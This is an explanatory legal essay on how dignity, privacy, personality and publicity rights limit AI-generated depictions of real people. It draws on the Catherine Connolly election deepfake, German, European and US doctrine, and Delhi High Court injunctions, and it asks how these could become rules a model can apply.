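# Constitutional rights as limits on what AI systems may generate about people

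## The rights involved and how courts weigh them

Generative AI can produce a convincing picture, recording or written account of a real person within seconds, usually without that person's knowledge. A *synthetic depiction* is any image, video, voice or text about a person that is generated or altered with AI. In India, Europe, the United States and China, people depicted this way have sued the makers, the platforms that carried the material and the companies that built the tools. They rely on dignity, privacy and personality rights, while the defendants usually rely on freedom of speech. The rulings differ considerably, partly because the depictions differ and partly because judges start from different rights and use different methods to decide.

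Asking a video generator for a realistic clip of a named politician saying something she never said raises most of the issues. Someone made such a clip of Catherine Connolly in October 2025, three days before Ireland voted for a new president. It imitated a bulletin of RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster. According to the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'*, a generated double of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Connolly had left the race. A generated Connolly then expressed regret over "the withdrawal of my candidacy and the ending of my campaign", and a double of the political correspondent Paul Cunningham said that the election was off and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would automatically become president. Connolly won the election, by a landslide according to a BBC report cited by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy.

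Connolly had an interest in her face and voice, in her standing with voters and in speaking only her own words. The two journalists also had an interest, because the clip used their credibility. Voters had an interest in knowing who was still running. The unknown maker had a weak interest in speaking freely, which would have been much stronger if the clip had ended with an obvious joke. The clip revealed no secrets and wasn't selling anything. The law has separate names for these interests, and a claim that fails under one may succeed under another.

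### Four overlapping rights

Dignity is a person's claim to be treated as a person, and never merely as material for someone else's use. Article 1 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, makes dignity inviolable, so a court that finds an intrusion on dignity itself does not weigh it against other rights. Indian courts derive a right to live with dignity from the constitutional right to life, and WIPO's *Combatting AI deepfakes to safeguard Indian cricketers' image rights* reports that the Delhi High Court has extended this right to AI-made likenesses. Dignity covers some wrongs that the other rights miss, such as *nudification*, the use of AI to make a clothed, identifiable person appear naked or partly naked. Nudification degrades its victim even if the picture is labelled "fake" and nobody profits from it.

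In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, the philosopher James Ravi Kirkpatrick (2026) explains this kind of wrong in terms of authority rather than dignity. Kirkpatrick starts from a case devised by Carl Öhman, in which someone makes a pornographic deepfake from photographs that the victim had put online, and the technology guarantees that the victim will never find out and that nobody else will ever see it. The deepfake causes no distress and damages no one's reputation. Kirkpatrick still thinks making it is wrong, because the maker has usurped the victim's authority over what their own face and body appear to do. Similarly, a creditor who forges the debtor's signature on a cheque for exactly the sum owed still wrongs the debtor. On this account, a disclaimer does not make a deepfake permissible, just as admitting to a forgery does not make the forgery permissible. Kirkpatrick concedes that some people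 do not share the intuition about the hidden deepfake, and discusses the philosophers Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins, who see nothing obviously wrong with one that its maker keeps entirely private.

Privacy protects a person's seclusion and private information. In 1960 the American scholar William Prosser sorted US privacy claims into four types: intrusion on someone's private affairs, disclosure of embarrassing private facts, publicity that puts someone in a false light, and appropriation of a name or likeness for one's own advantage. Kirkpatrick points out that intrusion and disclosure fit a deepfake badly, because the source photographs were already public and an event that never happened is not a private fact. False light suits the Connolly clip better, because somebody published it, but not every American state recognises that claim. Privacy also covers true information, so a chatbot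 that gives out someone's real diagnosis or home address can violate it.

The concept is much wider in Europe. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees respect for private life. The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the Convention, interprets private life to include a person's name, picture, and physical and moral integrity. The court calls a person's image "one of the chief attributes" of personality and infers a right to control how that image is used.

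*Personality rights* give people legal control over the use of their name, face, voice and reputation. They fit Connolly's case most closely. According to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2019), they include the right to one's own image and speech, the right to personal honour, and protection against false attribution of statements. An invented quotation can therefore violate these rights even if it is harmless or flattering, whereas a defamation claim requires damage to reputation. But the court also holds that nobody has an exclusive right to decide how others portray them.

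The *right of publicity*, the commercial part of personality rights, is control over profit made from one's identity. It is chiefly American and a matter of state law. In its best-known case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), a broadcaster had aired a performer's human cannonball act without his permission. The US Supreme Court rejected the broadcaster's free-speech defence, partly because performers need an economic incentive to create such acts. *Deepfakes, the Right of Publicity, and the Right to One's Own Image* (Karabegovic, 2026) describes how American courts have since come to treat the right as a kind of property, close to copyright, while Europeans treat the right to one's image as part of the person. The right of publicity therefore gives a celebrity a claim even against a tasteful and accurate advertisement that offends neither dignity nor privacy. It would do little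 for Connolly, because the clip advertised nothing. Karabegovic concludes that European law protects people more broadly than American law does, particularly against posts on social media.

### How a constitution reaches a private company

A constitution mainly binds the state, whereas video generators are run by private companies. *Horizontal effect* is the application of a constitutional right between private parties, and the German version of it dates from a dispute over a film. Erich Lüth, head of Hamburg's press office, had called on distributors to boycott a new film by Veit Harlan, who had made the anti-Semitic *Jud Süss* under the Nazis. A Hamburg court ordered Lüth to stop, relying on a broadly worded clause of the Civil Code. The Federal Constitutional Court (1958) reversed that order. It held that fundamental rights are mainly defences against the state but also express an order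 of values for the whole of the law. Civil courts must therefore read the general clauses of private law in light of those rights, and a civil judge who ignores them violates the constitution. The judgment, *BVerfGE 7, 198*, rejects both the view that basic rights restrain only the state and the view that they prevail against everyone in private dealings.

The effect is indirect, so someone in Connolly's position in Germany would sue under ordinary private law, which the judge would interpret in light of the constitution. In its 2019 decision about old press reports of a crime that remained online, the Federal Constitutional Court added that fundamental rights can bind a private company almost or fully as tightly as they bind the state if the company is as dominant as the state or provides the framework for public communication. A company that owns both a generator and the social network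 on which its output spreads comes nearer to that position than one that only sells a tool. The Strasbourg court holds that governments have a duty to protect people's images against abuse by other private parties, so a state can breach the Convention if its courts give a victim too little help.

Legislation can protect these rights more directly. The rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protect people in private disputes, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 6 November 2019* (2019), and judges reconcile the parties' rights through the ordinary legislation that applies. For synthetic depictions, that legislation includes EU data-protection law and the EU's AI Act. Some governments want more specific statutes. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of rules on misinformation, describes a 2025 Danish proposal to give people control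 over realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice through copyright law, and a 2024 French bill focused on labelling. Without a specific statute, victims can struggle to take legal action. In the Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake 'highlights gap in law'* (2025), the Dublin lawyer Jane Bourke called meaningful legal action over deepfake videos "a challenge" under current Irish law.

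In the United States, the Constitution mostly does not bind private companies. The First Amendment restrains government, so a user cannot invoke it against a developer whose model refuses a prompt, and a person depicted in a deepfake has no federal constitutional claim against the company that generated it. (State constitutions can differ; California's right to privacy, for example, applies to private parties.) The victim has to sue under state law, for instance for defamation or violation of the right of publicity. The defendant can then plead the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that a court awarding libel damages is exercising state power. Usually only the speaker in an American case has a constitutional right at stake, whereas in a German case both parties do.

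### Balancing

Most courts outside the United States decide these cases by *balancing* two rights against each other on the facts, and neither has priority in advance. German judges, however, start from a rough presumption that people may spread true facts in words but need a justification to spread images, and then refine it case by case.

The Strasbourg court set out the usual criteria in *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* (2012), which concerned magazine photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco and her husband on skiing holidays. Judges look first at whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest. They also consider how well known the person is and what the report is about, since a politician at work must tolerate more than a private individual. The other criteria are the person's earlier conduct towards the press, the content, form and reach of the publication, and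 the circumstances in which the photograph was taken, including consent. The German courts had let a magazine publish one photograph of the couple in a street in St Moritz because the article dealt with the illness of Caroline's father, the reigning prince. They had barred two similar pictures because the accompanying articles offered only entertainment. The Strasbourg judges unanimously accepted these decisions. They leave national courts a "margin of appreciation", a range within which different answers are all lawful, and need strong reasons to overrule a court that has applied the criteria. 5RB, a London barristers' chambers, writes in its note *von Hannover v Germany (No. 2)* that the ruling seems to have widened what the press may publish and perhaps made the boundary less clear.

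The criteria at first point in different directions for the Connolly clip. Connolly was a candidate for high office, and the clip's subject was of great general interest. The European Court of Human Rights' *Right to the protection of one's image* (2023) cites a case in which Austria's deputy prime minister lost a complaint about stickers that half covered his face with that of the far-right politician Jörg Haider, because the limits of acceptable criticism are wider for politicians. But nobody took those stickers for a photograph. A fabricated withdrawal contributes nothing to debate, and its form and timing weigh heavily against it. The last criterion needs some adaptation because it assumes that a camera was used. For a synthetic depiction, the nearest equivalent is whether the person depicted consented to its generation.

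### American scrutiny of speech restrictions

When someone challenges a law under the First Amendment, American judges examine the law more than the particular video. They consider whether the law restricts only unprotected speech, such as defamation, fraud, incitement, true threats and obscenity. Falsehood alone does not make speech unprotected. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals.

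When a law restricts protected speech, the level of scrutiny usually depends on whether it does so based on content. A limit on loudspeaker noise applies whatever the speaker says, and it survives *intermediate scrutiny* if it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Judges apply a similar middle standard to most restrictions on advertising. A law that singles out a subject or message normally faces *strict scrutiny*, which few laws survive because the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A ban on deceptive AI videos of candidates before an election restricts speech based on content. Honest elections are a compelling interest, but the state would still have to show why labels, quick corrections or existing defamation law would not be enough, which is the kind of argument California had to make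 in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

A law can also be challenged for *overbreadth*. Courts strike down a law if it forbids too much protected speech along with the speech it may forbid, and a challenger can rely on the law's effect on people who are not in court. A satirist can therefore get a statute struck down even if applying it to a fraudster would have been constitutional.

Private suits look more like balancing. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In publicity cases, judges weigh the commercial use of an identity against the expression in the work. Karabegovic finds it difficult to draw general conclusions about these cases because American courts decide them largely case by case. Still, the difference matters for anyone who wants to turn law into instructions, because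 strict scrutiny pushes legislators to write narrow rules in advance, while balancing gives judges a list of considerations to apply afterwards.

### What an interim injunction settles

Many of the rulings on AI depictions are *interim injunctions*, orders that a court makes before trial on a provisional view of the case. An Indian judge looks for a claim that is plausible on its face, harm that money could not repair, and a balance of convenience in the claimant's favour. An American judge considers similar factors and the public interest, and gives great weight to who will probably win. The order binds the parties immediately, but it does not finally settle the facts or the law, and the court can change or lift it later. In January 2026, for example, the Delhi High Court made such an order over an AI film that cast Akira Nandan, a member of a well-known film family, as its romantic lead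 without consent. Hogan Lovells' *Akira Nandan v. Sambhawaami Studios LLP & Ors* lists the order as interim. Courts sometimes make these orders before the defendant has appeared. The orders often end the dispute in practice, because the disputed material is offline and neither side wants to pay for a trial.

Indian claimants mostly use injunctions to stop depictions, whereas speakers in American free-speech cases often obtain them to stop the government from enforcing a statute.

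### Where a rule can apply

A rule about synthetic depictions can take hold at five points, from the building of the model to the aftermath.

1. Training data. Developers collect photographs and recordings long before anyone asks for a clip. The German constitutional court treats a person's say over opaque uses of their data as a separate right from protection against publications, so an objection to training needs different arguments from an objection to the clip.
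2. The user's request. The developer can have the model refuse a prompt that names a politician and supplies words for her.
3. The output. Software can check a finished clip for a known face, or add a visible label or a hidden mark, before the user receives it.
4. Publication. Most of the older law on image and reputation applies here, to whoever posts or prints the material.
5. Removal after complaint. Meta took the Connolly video down after Ireland's Electoral Commission raised concerns. By then it had almost 30,000 views on Facebook, according to an Irish Times report that the AI Incident Database collects. The commission's head, Art O'Leary, told a parliamentary committee that tackling such videos is like "whack-a-mole", as RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'* reports.

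Kirkpatrick's argument bears on the choice between them. The generator has to refuse if making the depiction is already a wrong. If only spreading it is wrong, refusal is a precaution, and the main duty lies with the people who publish it and the platforms that host it.

### The test of a usable specification

A *model specification* is a developer's written set of rules for how its AI model should respond. Legal rules could be included only in a form the model can follow. A *usable specification* is a rule that a model can apply with the information it has when it generates a response, and that two careful readers would apply the same way. To apply a rule about depictions of people, a model would need to know who is depicted, whether they consented, what the audience will believe, and what the depiction is for.

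The Connolly prompt gives her name, which makes the first item easy, but other cases can be harder. An *identifiable person* is a real individual whom viewers or listeners can recognise in a depiction, and they may do so using information from outside it. In *Kahn v. Germany* (2016), magazines had hidden or pixelated the faces of a footballer's children, but readers could still identify them from their parents and the accompanying text. A caption that a user adds later can also make an anonymous figure identifiable.

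A model generally has only the user's word that the person depicted consented. Connolly's own campaign, for example, might have ordered a nearly identical clip to teach supporters what a fake looks like. Consent also covers only what the person agreed to. Kirkpatrick imagines a pornographic actor who agreed to a scene, and a deepfaker who recreates it frame by frame with a body double and the actor's face. The actor's consent to the original does not cover the copy.

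The AI Act makes belief part of its definition of a deep fake, which Karabegovic quotes as covering content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". A model can assess how realistic its own clip looks, but it cannot predict whether someone will later cut off the label or the punchline. Purpose is even harder to determine, since a liar and a satirist can type the same words. In the *Von Hannover* litigation, the article beside the photograph decided the case, whereas an image generator produces only the picture.

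The same litigation shows how hard it is for careful readers to agree. The Hamburg Regional Court barred all three photographs, the Court of Appeal allowed all three, and the Federal Court of Justice allowed one and barred two, although all the judges were experienced and had full files and months to think. A flat rule against undressing identifiable people is much easier for a model to apply, because it doesn't depend on what the audience believes or on the purpose of the image. A developer could write an equally flat rule for the Connolly request, to refuse any realistic video in which a real candidate announces something she has not announced. Two readers would apply that rule the same way, but it would also block satire that a court would protect.

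## India: injunctions based on the right to life and dignity

People who sue over synthetic depictions in India rely on Article 21 of the Constitution, under which nobody may lose life or personal liberty except by a procedure established by law. The Constitution has no article on privacy, reputation or the use of a person's image, but the Supreme Court has long interpreted "life" in Article 21 to mean a life with dignity. Defendants can rely on Article 19(1)(a), which gives every citizen freedom of speech and expression. The state may restrict that freedom only by reasonable laws on the grounds listed in Article 19(2), which include public order, decency or morality, and defamation, but not privacy.

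Many of the AI cases have gone to the Delhi High Court, whose judges often grant an interim injunction on the day they register the suit. These orders are usually *ex parte*, meaning the judge has not heard from the person who made the depiction.

### How Article 21 came to cover identity

The case law starts with *R. Rajagopal v. State of Tamil Nadu* (1994). A Tamil magazine planned to serialise the autobiography of Auto Shankar, who was awaiting execution for six murders. The autobiography described his dealings with police and prison officers, and the prison authorities warned the publisher not to print it, claiming that Shankar had not written it. The Supreme Court ruled for the magazine. It held that officials who fear defamation cannot stop a publication in advance and must sue afterwards. The magazine could print anything that appeared in public records, and risked liability only if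 it went further into Shankar's private life.

The judges in *Rajagopal* also described privacy in general terms, and Justice Prathiba M. Singh quoted that description at length in a deepfake case, the Delhi High Court's *Anil Kapoor v. Simply Life India & Ors* (2023). Under that description, a person can sue others for invading their privacy, and the Constitution protects it against the government. A private party commits the wrong by using someone's name or likeness without consent, "for advertising — or non-advertising — purposes", or by publishing their life story without consent, "whether laudatory or otherwise". On this wording, the claimant does not need to show profit or insult. A judgment in favour of a publisher now supports orders that stop publication before trial, which is a little odd. The two can be reconciled, since *Rajagopal* restrained the state's officers and not private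 claimants, but the Supreme Court's wariness about stopping speech in advance is mostly absent from the later cases.

In *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), a retired judge challenged Aadhaar, the government's biometric identity scheme. The government argued that the Constitution contained no right to privacy, citing Supreme Court judgments from the 1950s and 1960s. All nine judges held that privacy is part of Article 21. Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul, in a separate opinion, wrote that people should be able to control how others portray them to the world, and to stop others from using their name and image commercially without consent. That passage is the closest the Supreme Court has come in this line of cases to endorsing personality rights, but it was one judge's opinion in a case about a government database.

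In *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2023), four of the five judges held that people can enforce Articles 19 and 21 against private persons as well as the state. A state minister had dismissed a gang rape as a political conspiracy, and the victims' family asked the court whether one person's speech could violate another's rights under Article 21. The ruling gives these rights a stronger horizontal effect than in Germany, where the constitution influences private disputes through the civil code. Justice B.V. Nagarathna dissented on this point because she thought ordinary law already dealt with private wrongs.

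The same judgment also helps defendants, because it held that the grounds for restricting speech in Article 19(2) are exhaustive and that a court cannot add to them by invoking another person's fundamental right. A claimant who uses *Kaushal Kishor* to bring Article 21 into a private dispute therefore has to explain which listed ground the depiction falls under. A pornographic deepfake offends decency, and an invented confession is probably defamatory. A harmless video of an actor riding a motorcycle is much harder to fit under any of the grounds. The Delhi judges have not yet addressed this problem directly, and none of the six Delhi orders examined most closely below (Kapoor, Shamani, Devgn, Nandan, Bapu and Sinha) cites *Puttaswamy* or *Kaushal Kishor*.

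### A singing doll and some cricket cards

The Delhi judges do cite *DM Entertainment v. Baby Gift House* (2010), in which shops were selling dolls made to resemble Daler Mehndi, a Punjabi pop singer, and the company that managed his rights sued. Justice S. Ravindra Bhat set out a two-step test. The claimant must be identifiable from the unauthorised use, and the use must be substantial enough to show that the defendant took the claimant's persona or some essential part of it. The use is wrongful because the defendant gains commercially from something they did not earn. A claimant alleging false endorsement must also prove that consumers were likely to believe the endorsement was real.

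Justice Bhat also warned that too much emphasis on famous people's publicity rights could chill free speech. Caricature, lampooning and parody, whether in newspaper cartoons, theatre, films or songs, might therefore not infringe those rights, since otherwise the public would lose a whole genre. A celebrity who thinks a parody defames them can sue for damages.

In *Digital Collectibles v. Galactus Funware* (2023), a seller of officially licensed digital cards of cricketers, joined by several of the players, sued a rival fantasy-cricket platform whose cards used players' names, statistics and drawn likenesses without a licence. Justice Amit Bansal refused an interim injunction. He held that the right of publicity in India is not absolute, that anyone may use public facts such as a player's name and scores, and that Article 19(1)(a) protects the use of celebrities' names and images in satire,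 art, news, scholarship and similar work. He treated the wrong as close to passing off, in which a trader pretends that its goods come from somebody else, so deception was central. The rival platform had carried a disclaimer.

Both sides fully argued *Galactus*, and the celebrities lost. Five months later, Anil Kapoor's lawyers had to distinguish it from his case. They told the court that the platform in *Galactus* would have gone out of business without the players' images, had displayed a disclaimer, and had not used real photographs. The first point does not help much, since depending on other people's faces hardly makes a business more deserving. The other two are stronger, because a realistic deepfake with no label can mislead people.

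### Anil Kapoor

Kapoor is a Bollywood star known abroad for *Slumdog Millionaire*. His complaint covered a motivational-speaking company that claimed it could book him, sellers of mugs, masks and forged autographs, three people squatting on domain names, and fake pornographic videos. Among the defendants who used AI, one made deepfakes that put Kapoor's face on the actress Katrina Kaif, and another depicted him as Disney characters. He also claimed rights over the word *jhakaas*, Marathi slang for "fantastic", which he had made famous in a film.

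Justice Singh found that Kapoor had a provisional case based on his livelihood, privacy and right to live with dignity. She accepted that free speech protects news, satire, criticism and "parody that is authentic", but held that speech becomes illegal if it crosses a line and results in "tarnishment, blackening or jeopardises the individual's personality". This line is hard to draw, because satire usually tries to tarnish its target. Kapoor's lawyers had also filed a picture of Gandhi with a gun to show how others were treating famous people. Justice Singh said that some might see satire in it, but that society in general would find it offensive. Justice Bhat's test would not have depended on what society finds offensive.

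The order bound sixteen named defendants, mostly merchandise sellers and small content makers. It barred them from using Kapoor's name, likeness, voice or "any other aspects of his persona" to create merchandise or ringtones, and from misusing them with AI. It also required immediate action from three registrars, which had to lock the disputed domain names, and from internet providers, which had to take down 44 listed links. The government had to block those links and any others that might carry pornographic videos of him.

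No AI developer was a defendant in Kapoor's case, so none had to make its model follow the order. A model could certainly refuse to make pornography with Kapoor's face, but it could not sensibly refuse to write his catchphrase, *jhakaas*. Other cases are unclear because the key clause covers use of AI "either for monetary gains or otherwise" to create videos and photographs "for commercial purposes". Careful readers could disagree about whether that forbids a fan's free cartoon.

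### The film with Akira Nandan in the lead

Akira Nandan was a 21-year-old student when he sued in January 2026. His father, Pawan Kalyan, is a Telugu film star and deputy chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, and his mother, Renu Desai, is an actress and director. Nandan had played one cameo, contributed to the music of a film and posted piano videos on YouTube. Sambhawaami Studios made him the romantic lead of *AI Love Story*, a roughly hour-long film that it advertised as the world's first global AI movie. The Telugu version had more than 1.1 million views and the English version more than 24,000.

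In the Delhi High Court's *Akira Desai alias Akira Nandan v. Sambhawaami Studios LLP & Ors* (2026), Justice Tushar Rao Gedela had to decide whether someone with a career as short as Nandan's had a persona to protect. He thought the film showed that Nandan did, because nobody would use AI to cast him in the lead if his image were not distinctive. This reasoning is circular, since every victim of an elaborate deepfake could say the same. But it makes it easier for less famous people to sue, which may not be a bad thing.

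The order bound the studio, Google as owner of YouTube, Meta, the other defendants and unknown "John Does". Its first ban covers the film, anything related to it, and the imitation of "any facet" of Nandan's personality on any online platform by any technology. This ban applies equally to the studio and the platforms, so Google and Meta are also forbidden to create the film. Another clause forbids anyone to exploit the following without his express consent "for any commercial and/or personal gain and/or otherwise": the names "Akira", "Akira Nandan" and variants, his face, his voice and speech patterns, his gestures and "signature poses", his characters and dialogues, and any deepfake. The words "and/or otherwise" remove the commercial element of *DM Entertainment*. The order also forbids distortions that harm his reputation.

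The defendants had to take down a list of links "forthwith". Meta, however, would first tell the users concerned to remove their posts within 72 hours, and would then remove any they left up. It also had three weeks to give Nandan the account holders' details. Lawyers for Google and Meta said their clients would comply.

By the day before the hearing, the full-length film and its trailer were already private on YouTube, and mostly short clips remained online. One, which users had remixed more than 17,000 times, showed Nandan walking beside a cheetah. Another showed him farming with his father, and a third was a cartoon-style clip with 34 likes. Justice Gedela quoted Justice Bhat's whole passage on caricature and parody, but the order made no exception for either.

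A model could not carry out the order as worded. Nandan told the court that his mother had named him after the director Akira Kurosawa, and a filter on "Akira" would block Kurosawa too. A filter on "Akira Nandan" would be sensible but would miss a user who asks for "Pawan Kalyan's son" or uploads a photograph. Two readers are unlikely to agree on which gestures are exclusively his, and a model cannot check for express consent. Even the judge had trouble with one image, which showed Nandan embracing a 14-year-old girl. Nandan's lawyer said it was AI-generated, and Justice Gedela treated the matter as grave "if that is so".

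A developer could still write a usable rule that follows the spirit of the order by barring a system from generating a realistic likeness or voice of a named private or semi-public person in a drama without evidence of consent. This rule would have stopped *AI Love Story*, assuming that the studio named Nandan or supplied his photographs. Justice Gedela seems to have thought the court's own method also needed work, because he asked the lawyers for Nandan, Google and Meta to help him devise a proper procedure for such orders.

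### Sonakshi Sinha and the chatbots

The Bollywood actress Sonakshi Sinha sued two companies whose products generate depictions of people. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, where users build chatbots and talk to them, and the other company operates a similar site, Janitor AI. According to the Delhi High Court's *Sonakshi Sinha v. Character Technologies Inc & Ors* (2026), Character.AI users can describe a character's personality and a scenario, and can upload recordings to give the character a voice. Users had made several bots that presented themselves as Sinha, and her lawyers said that many of the conversations were obscene. She also sued fourteen businesses or accounts that she accused of using her likeness to promote clothes, jewellery and other goods.

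Justice Jyoti Singh granted the injunction on 20 March 2026. Legal Era's *Delhi High Court Seeks Clarity in Sonakshi Sinha's AI Misuse Suit* reports that she had earlier found it unclear which content allegedly infringed and had told Sinha to list the web addresses for each defendant. The annexure to the order follows that form, listing three chats on Character.AI and two character pages on Janitor AI, one of which has a sexualised title.

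The order bound the two chatbot companies, the retailers, John Does and "their subscribers", which on its face includes every Character.AI account holder. It forbade them to exploit Sinha's name, image, voice, likeness or any other attribute of her persona without consent, "for any commercial and/or personal gain", through technology expressly including AI chatbots. The companies had 36 hours from receipt to take down the listed addresses. Neither chatbot company had appeared, because the judge had excused Sinha from notifying them beforehand. The judge set the next hearing for 6 July 2026.

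Deleting five pages within 36 hours is easy. A model would have to follow the ban on future use while generating, and that ban has two quite different parts. If a user's character description says that the bot is Sonakshi Sinha, the model has the information it needs to comply. Two readers would apply the rule "Do not speak in the first person as a real, living person who has not agreed to it" the same way in nearly every case. The same is true of a rule against cloning her voice from an uploaded recording that bears her name. A bot called Rajjo, after her character in *Dabangg*, is a less clear case, since the role belongs at least partly to the film's makers.

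Taken literally, though, the ban would cover even a chatbot that tells a user which films Sinha has appeared in, because the chatbot uses her name and the company earns money from the conversation. The order avoids this absurd result only by limiting itself to uses that amount "to violation of Plaintiff's personality/publicity rights", so readers must consult the case law to learn what is banned. A lawyer can do that, but for a model someone would need to work out the rule in advance. *DM Entertainment* and *Galactus* both suggest that news, biography and obvious parody of Sinha would stay lawful.

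### Parody, put off for a separate suit

Justice Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora has been more careful about this than her colleagues. In *Raj Shamani & Anr. v. John Doe/Ashok Kumar & Ors* (Delhi High Court, 2025), Shamani, who hosts the business podcast *Figuring Out*, sued in November 2025 over fake endorsements, sites that pretended to take bookings for him, AI-made videos, Telegram bots that impersonated him, and some videos openly labelled as parody. She set a 72-hour deadline for removing links in six categories, including AI-generated or deepfake content and unauthorised chatbots. Shamani could later ask the platforms to remove identical copies, and they had 48 hours to do so or tell him their reservations.

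She made no order against the parodies, which involved four defendants. She said that trying those defendants with the impersonators would "embarrass the trial" because their defences would be materially different. Shamani would have to bring a separate action over parody, lampooning, satire or criticism.

This was a procedural decision and did not establish that AI parody is lawful. In the same order, the judge told Google to hand over subscriber details for three of the four parody defendants, so they kept their videos online but lost their anonymity. One channel that the judge ordered taken down had imitated the look of Shamani's podcast, put his name in the title and included many sexually explicit jokes. Its operators might also have argued that it was parody, but nobody appeared in court on its behalf.

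Ten days later she took a similarly restrained approach in the Delhi High Court case *Ajay alias Vishal Veeru Devgan v. The Artists Planet & Ors* (2025), brought by the actor Ajay Devgn. She barred the sale of merchandise and ordered the removal of obscene or humiliating AI images, but left up some posts by a fan page because they seemed neither commercial nor obscene and she wanted to hear the page's owner first. Devgn's lawyer had also argued that people should need permission before using his name or image as a prompt for a generative AI tool. Her order forbids exploiting his identity through generative AI, but it does not require permission merely to use his name or image in a prompt.

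Developers can use these distinctions. Courts order impersonation, false endorsement and sexual content removed at once, but hear the other side before deciding on labelled parody and harmless fan images. A model can often tell which group a request belongs to, at least if any parody is obvious from the clip itself.

Other judges of the same court have not taken the same approach. In February 2026 Justice Jyoti Singh considered a meme-style video that put Swami Ramdev, a yoga teacher with a large consumer-goods business, next to another spiritual figure. SCC Online's *Delhi High Court protects Swami Ramdev's Personality Rights* reports that she found the video ridiculed and trivialised him, and that she granted an injunction covering AI-generated content. Some of the material was plainly harmful, such as fake endorsements of medicines, but ridicule is also a normal part of parody. Justice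 Gedela later granted the preacher Aniruddhacharya an order that extends to "unauthorised meme-style content", according to Sourav (2026) in *Delhi HC Grants Ex-Parte Injunction to Protect Aniruddhacharya Ji Maharaj's Personality Rights*. A developer who reads only the Shamani order would allow an AI meme that both these orders could forbid.

### A guru who did not want to be a god

Aniruddha Dhairyadhar Joshi, known as Aniruddha Bapu, is a Mumbai doctor whom a large following reveres as a spiritual teacher. In February 2026 he sued over AI-generated pictures that his own devotees had made, none of which ridiculed him. According to the list attached to the Delhi High Court's *Dr Aniruddha Dhairyadhar Joshi v. John Does Ashok Kumars & Ors* (2026), they showed him driving a car with gods, cutting a cake with gods, sitting as a child in a goddess's lap, riding an eagle and looking out through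 a third eye, as well as cycling, holding a baby and standing in falling snow.

Joshi also had ordinary complaints, about false product endorsements and fabricated sermons that viewers took for real. He objected to the devotional images because, he said, treating him as God contradicted what he taught and might hurt sincere followers. Legal Era's *Delhi High Court Protects Personality Rights of Spiritual Leader Aniruddha Bapu* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the court, "I am not a god." Justice Gedela called the suit very surprising but sympathised, remarking that even if devotion had inspired the pictures, Joshi did not want them. The judge also worried that people who made admiring images now might make other kinds later.

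Meta opposed the order, which platforms seldom do in these cases. Its lawyer argued that none of the material was infringing because devotees were only expressing their faith. Justice Gedela said he would consider that argument at the final hearing, and granted the injunction. Google, Meta and X had to remove the listed content, and similar content uploaded from India, within 48 hours of a complaint from Joshi. They also had to disclose the uploaders' details within three weeks. The unknown creators had to delete their images and hand over copies with metadata. The judge scheduled the case for 25 August 2026.

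The right to dignity seems to cover flattering depictions too. *Rajagopal* makes consent decisive for a life story "whether laudatory or otherwise", and Kirkpatrick's argument about authority over one's own face does not depend on insult. A religious teacher who says he is human has an especially good reason to object to a picture that gives him a third eye, because it attributes to him a claim he rejects. His position is similar to that of a politician shown in a generated clip endorsing a party he does not support.

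*DM Entertainment* weighs against Joshi's claim. Most of the devotees were not selling anything, nobody could think that Joshi had really ridden an eagle, and religious art has long shown teachers in divine company. The devotees also have freedom of speech and, under Article 25 of the Constitution, freedom of religion, but nobody was in court to argue for either right on their behalf. The claim is weakest for the bicycle and snow pictures. They only show Joshi on an outing, and a right to forbid them would let him forbid any AI picture of himself.

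The interim order treats two kinds of image alike, though they are better considered separately. Dignity is a serious reason to stop an image that attributes to a living person a belief or status they publicly disown, even if the maker meant it kindly. If an image shows the person doing something pleasant and trivial, there is little reason to stop it beyond the person's wish. A model could apply a narrower rule that blocks only the first kind, but this would require information that Joshi rejects worship. The model would have that only from general information about him, and most people leave no public record of how they would like to be admired. A rule that any depiction requires consent is easier for a model to follow, but it restricts the devotees much more.

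### The 2026 rules on synthetic content

While the courts were issuing these orders, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) wrote a general rule, amending the Information Technology Rules on 10 February 2026 with effect from 20 February. The amendments cover audio and visual material made or altered by computer so that it seems real. According to Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, the definition excludes routine editing, accessibility improvements and some educational uses. Satire is not among these exclusions. The rules on synthetic content do not cover text, so they would apply to a bot that speaks in Sonakshi Sinha's voice but not to one that only types as her.

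The most important duty for AI developers is in the new Rule 3(3), which requires intermediaries that offer tools for making synthetic content to take reasonable technical measures to stop users from creating unlawful content. This includes child abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, obscene content, false documents, and depictions that falsely portray a real person or event in a way likely to deceive. The Connolly clip would fall into the last category. An obvious joke about her would not, because it is unlikely to deceive anyone, though a model still has to predict how the joke will look outside the conversation. It is also debatable whether a company that answers prompts with its own model is an "intermediary", since the Information Technology Act defines the term as someone who handles electronic records on another person's behalf.

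Lawful synthetic content must carry a prominent label, though MeitY dropped its earlier proposal that the label fill a tenth of the picture. Providers must also embed permanent metadata or another marker of origin where technically feasible, and must not let users remove it. According to Chambers, large social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and display a label if it is. Every intermediary must remind its users of the rules at least every three months (SCC Online, 2026).

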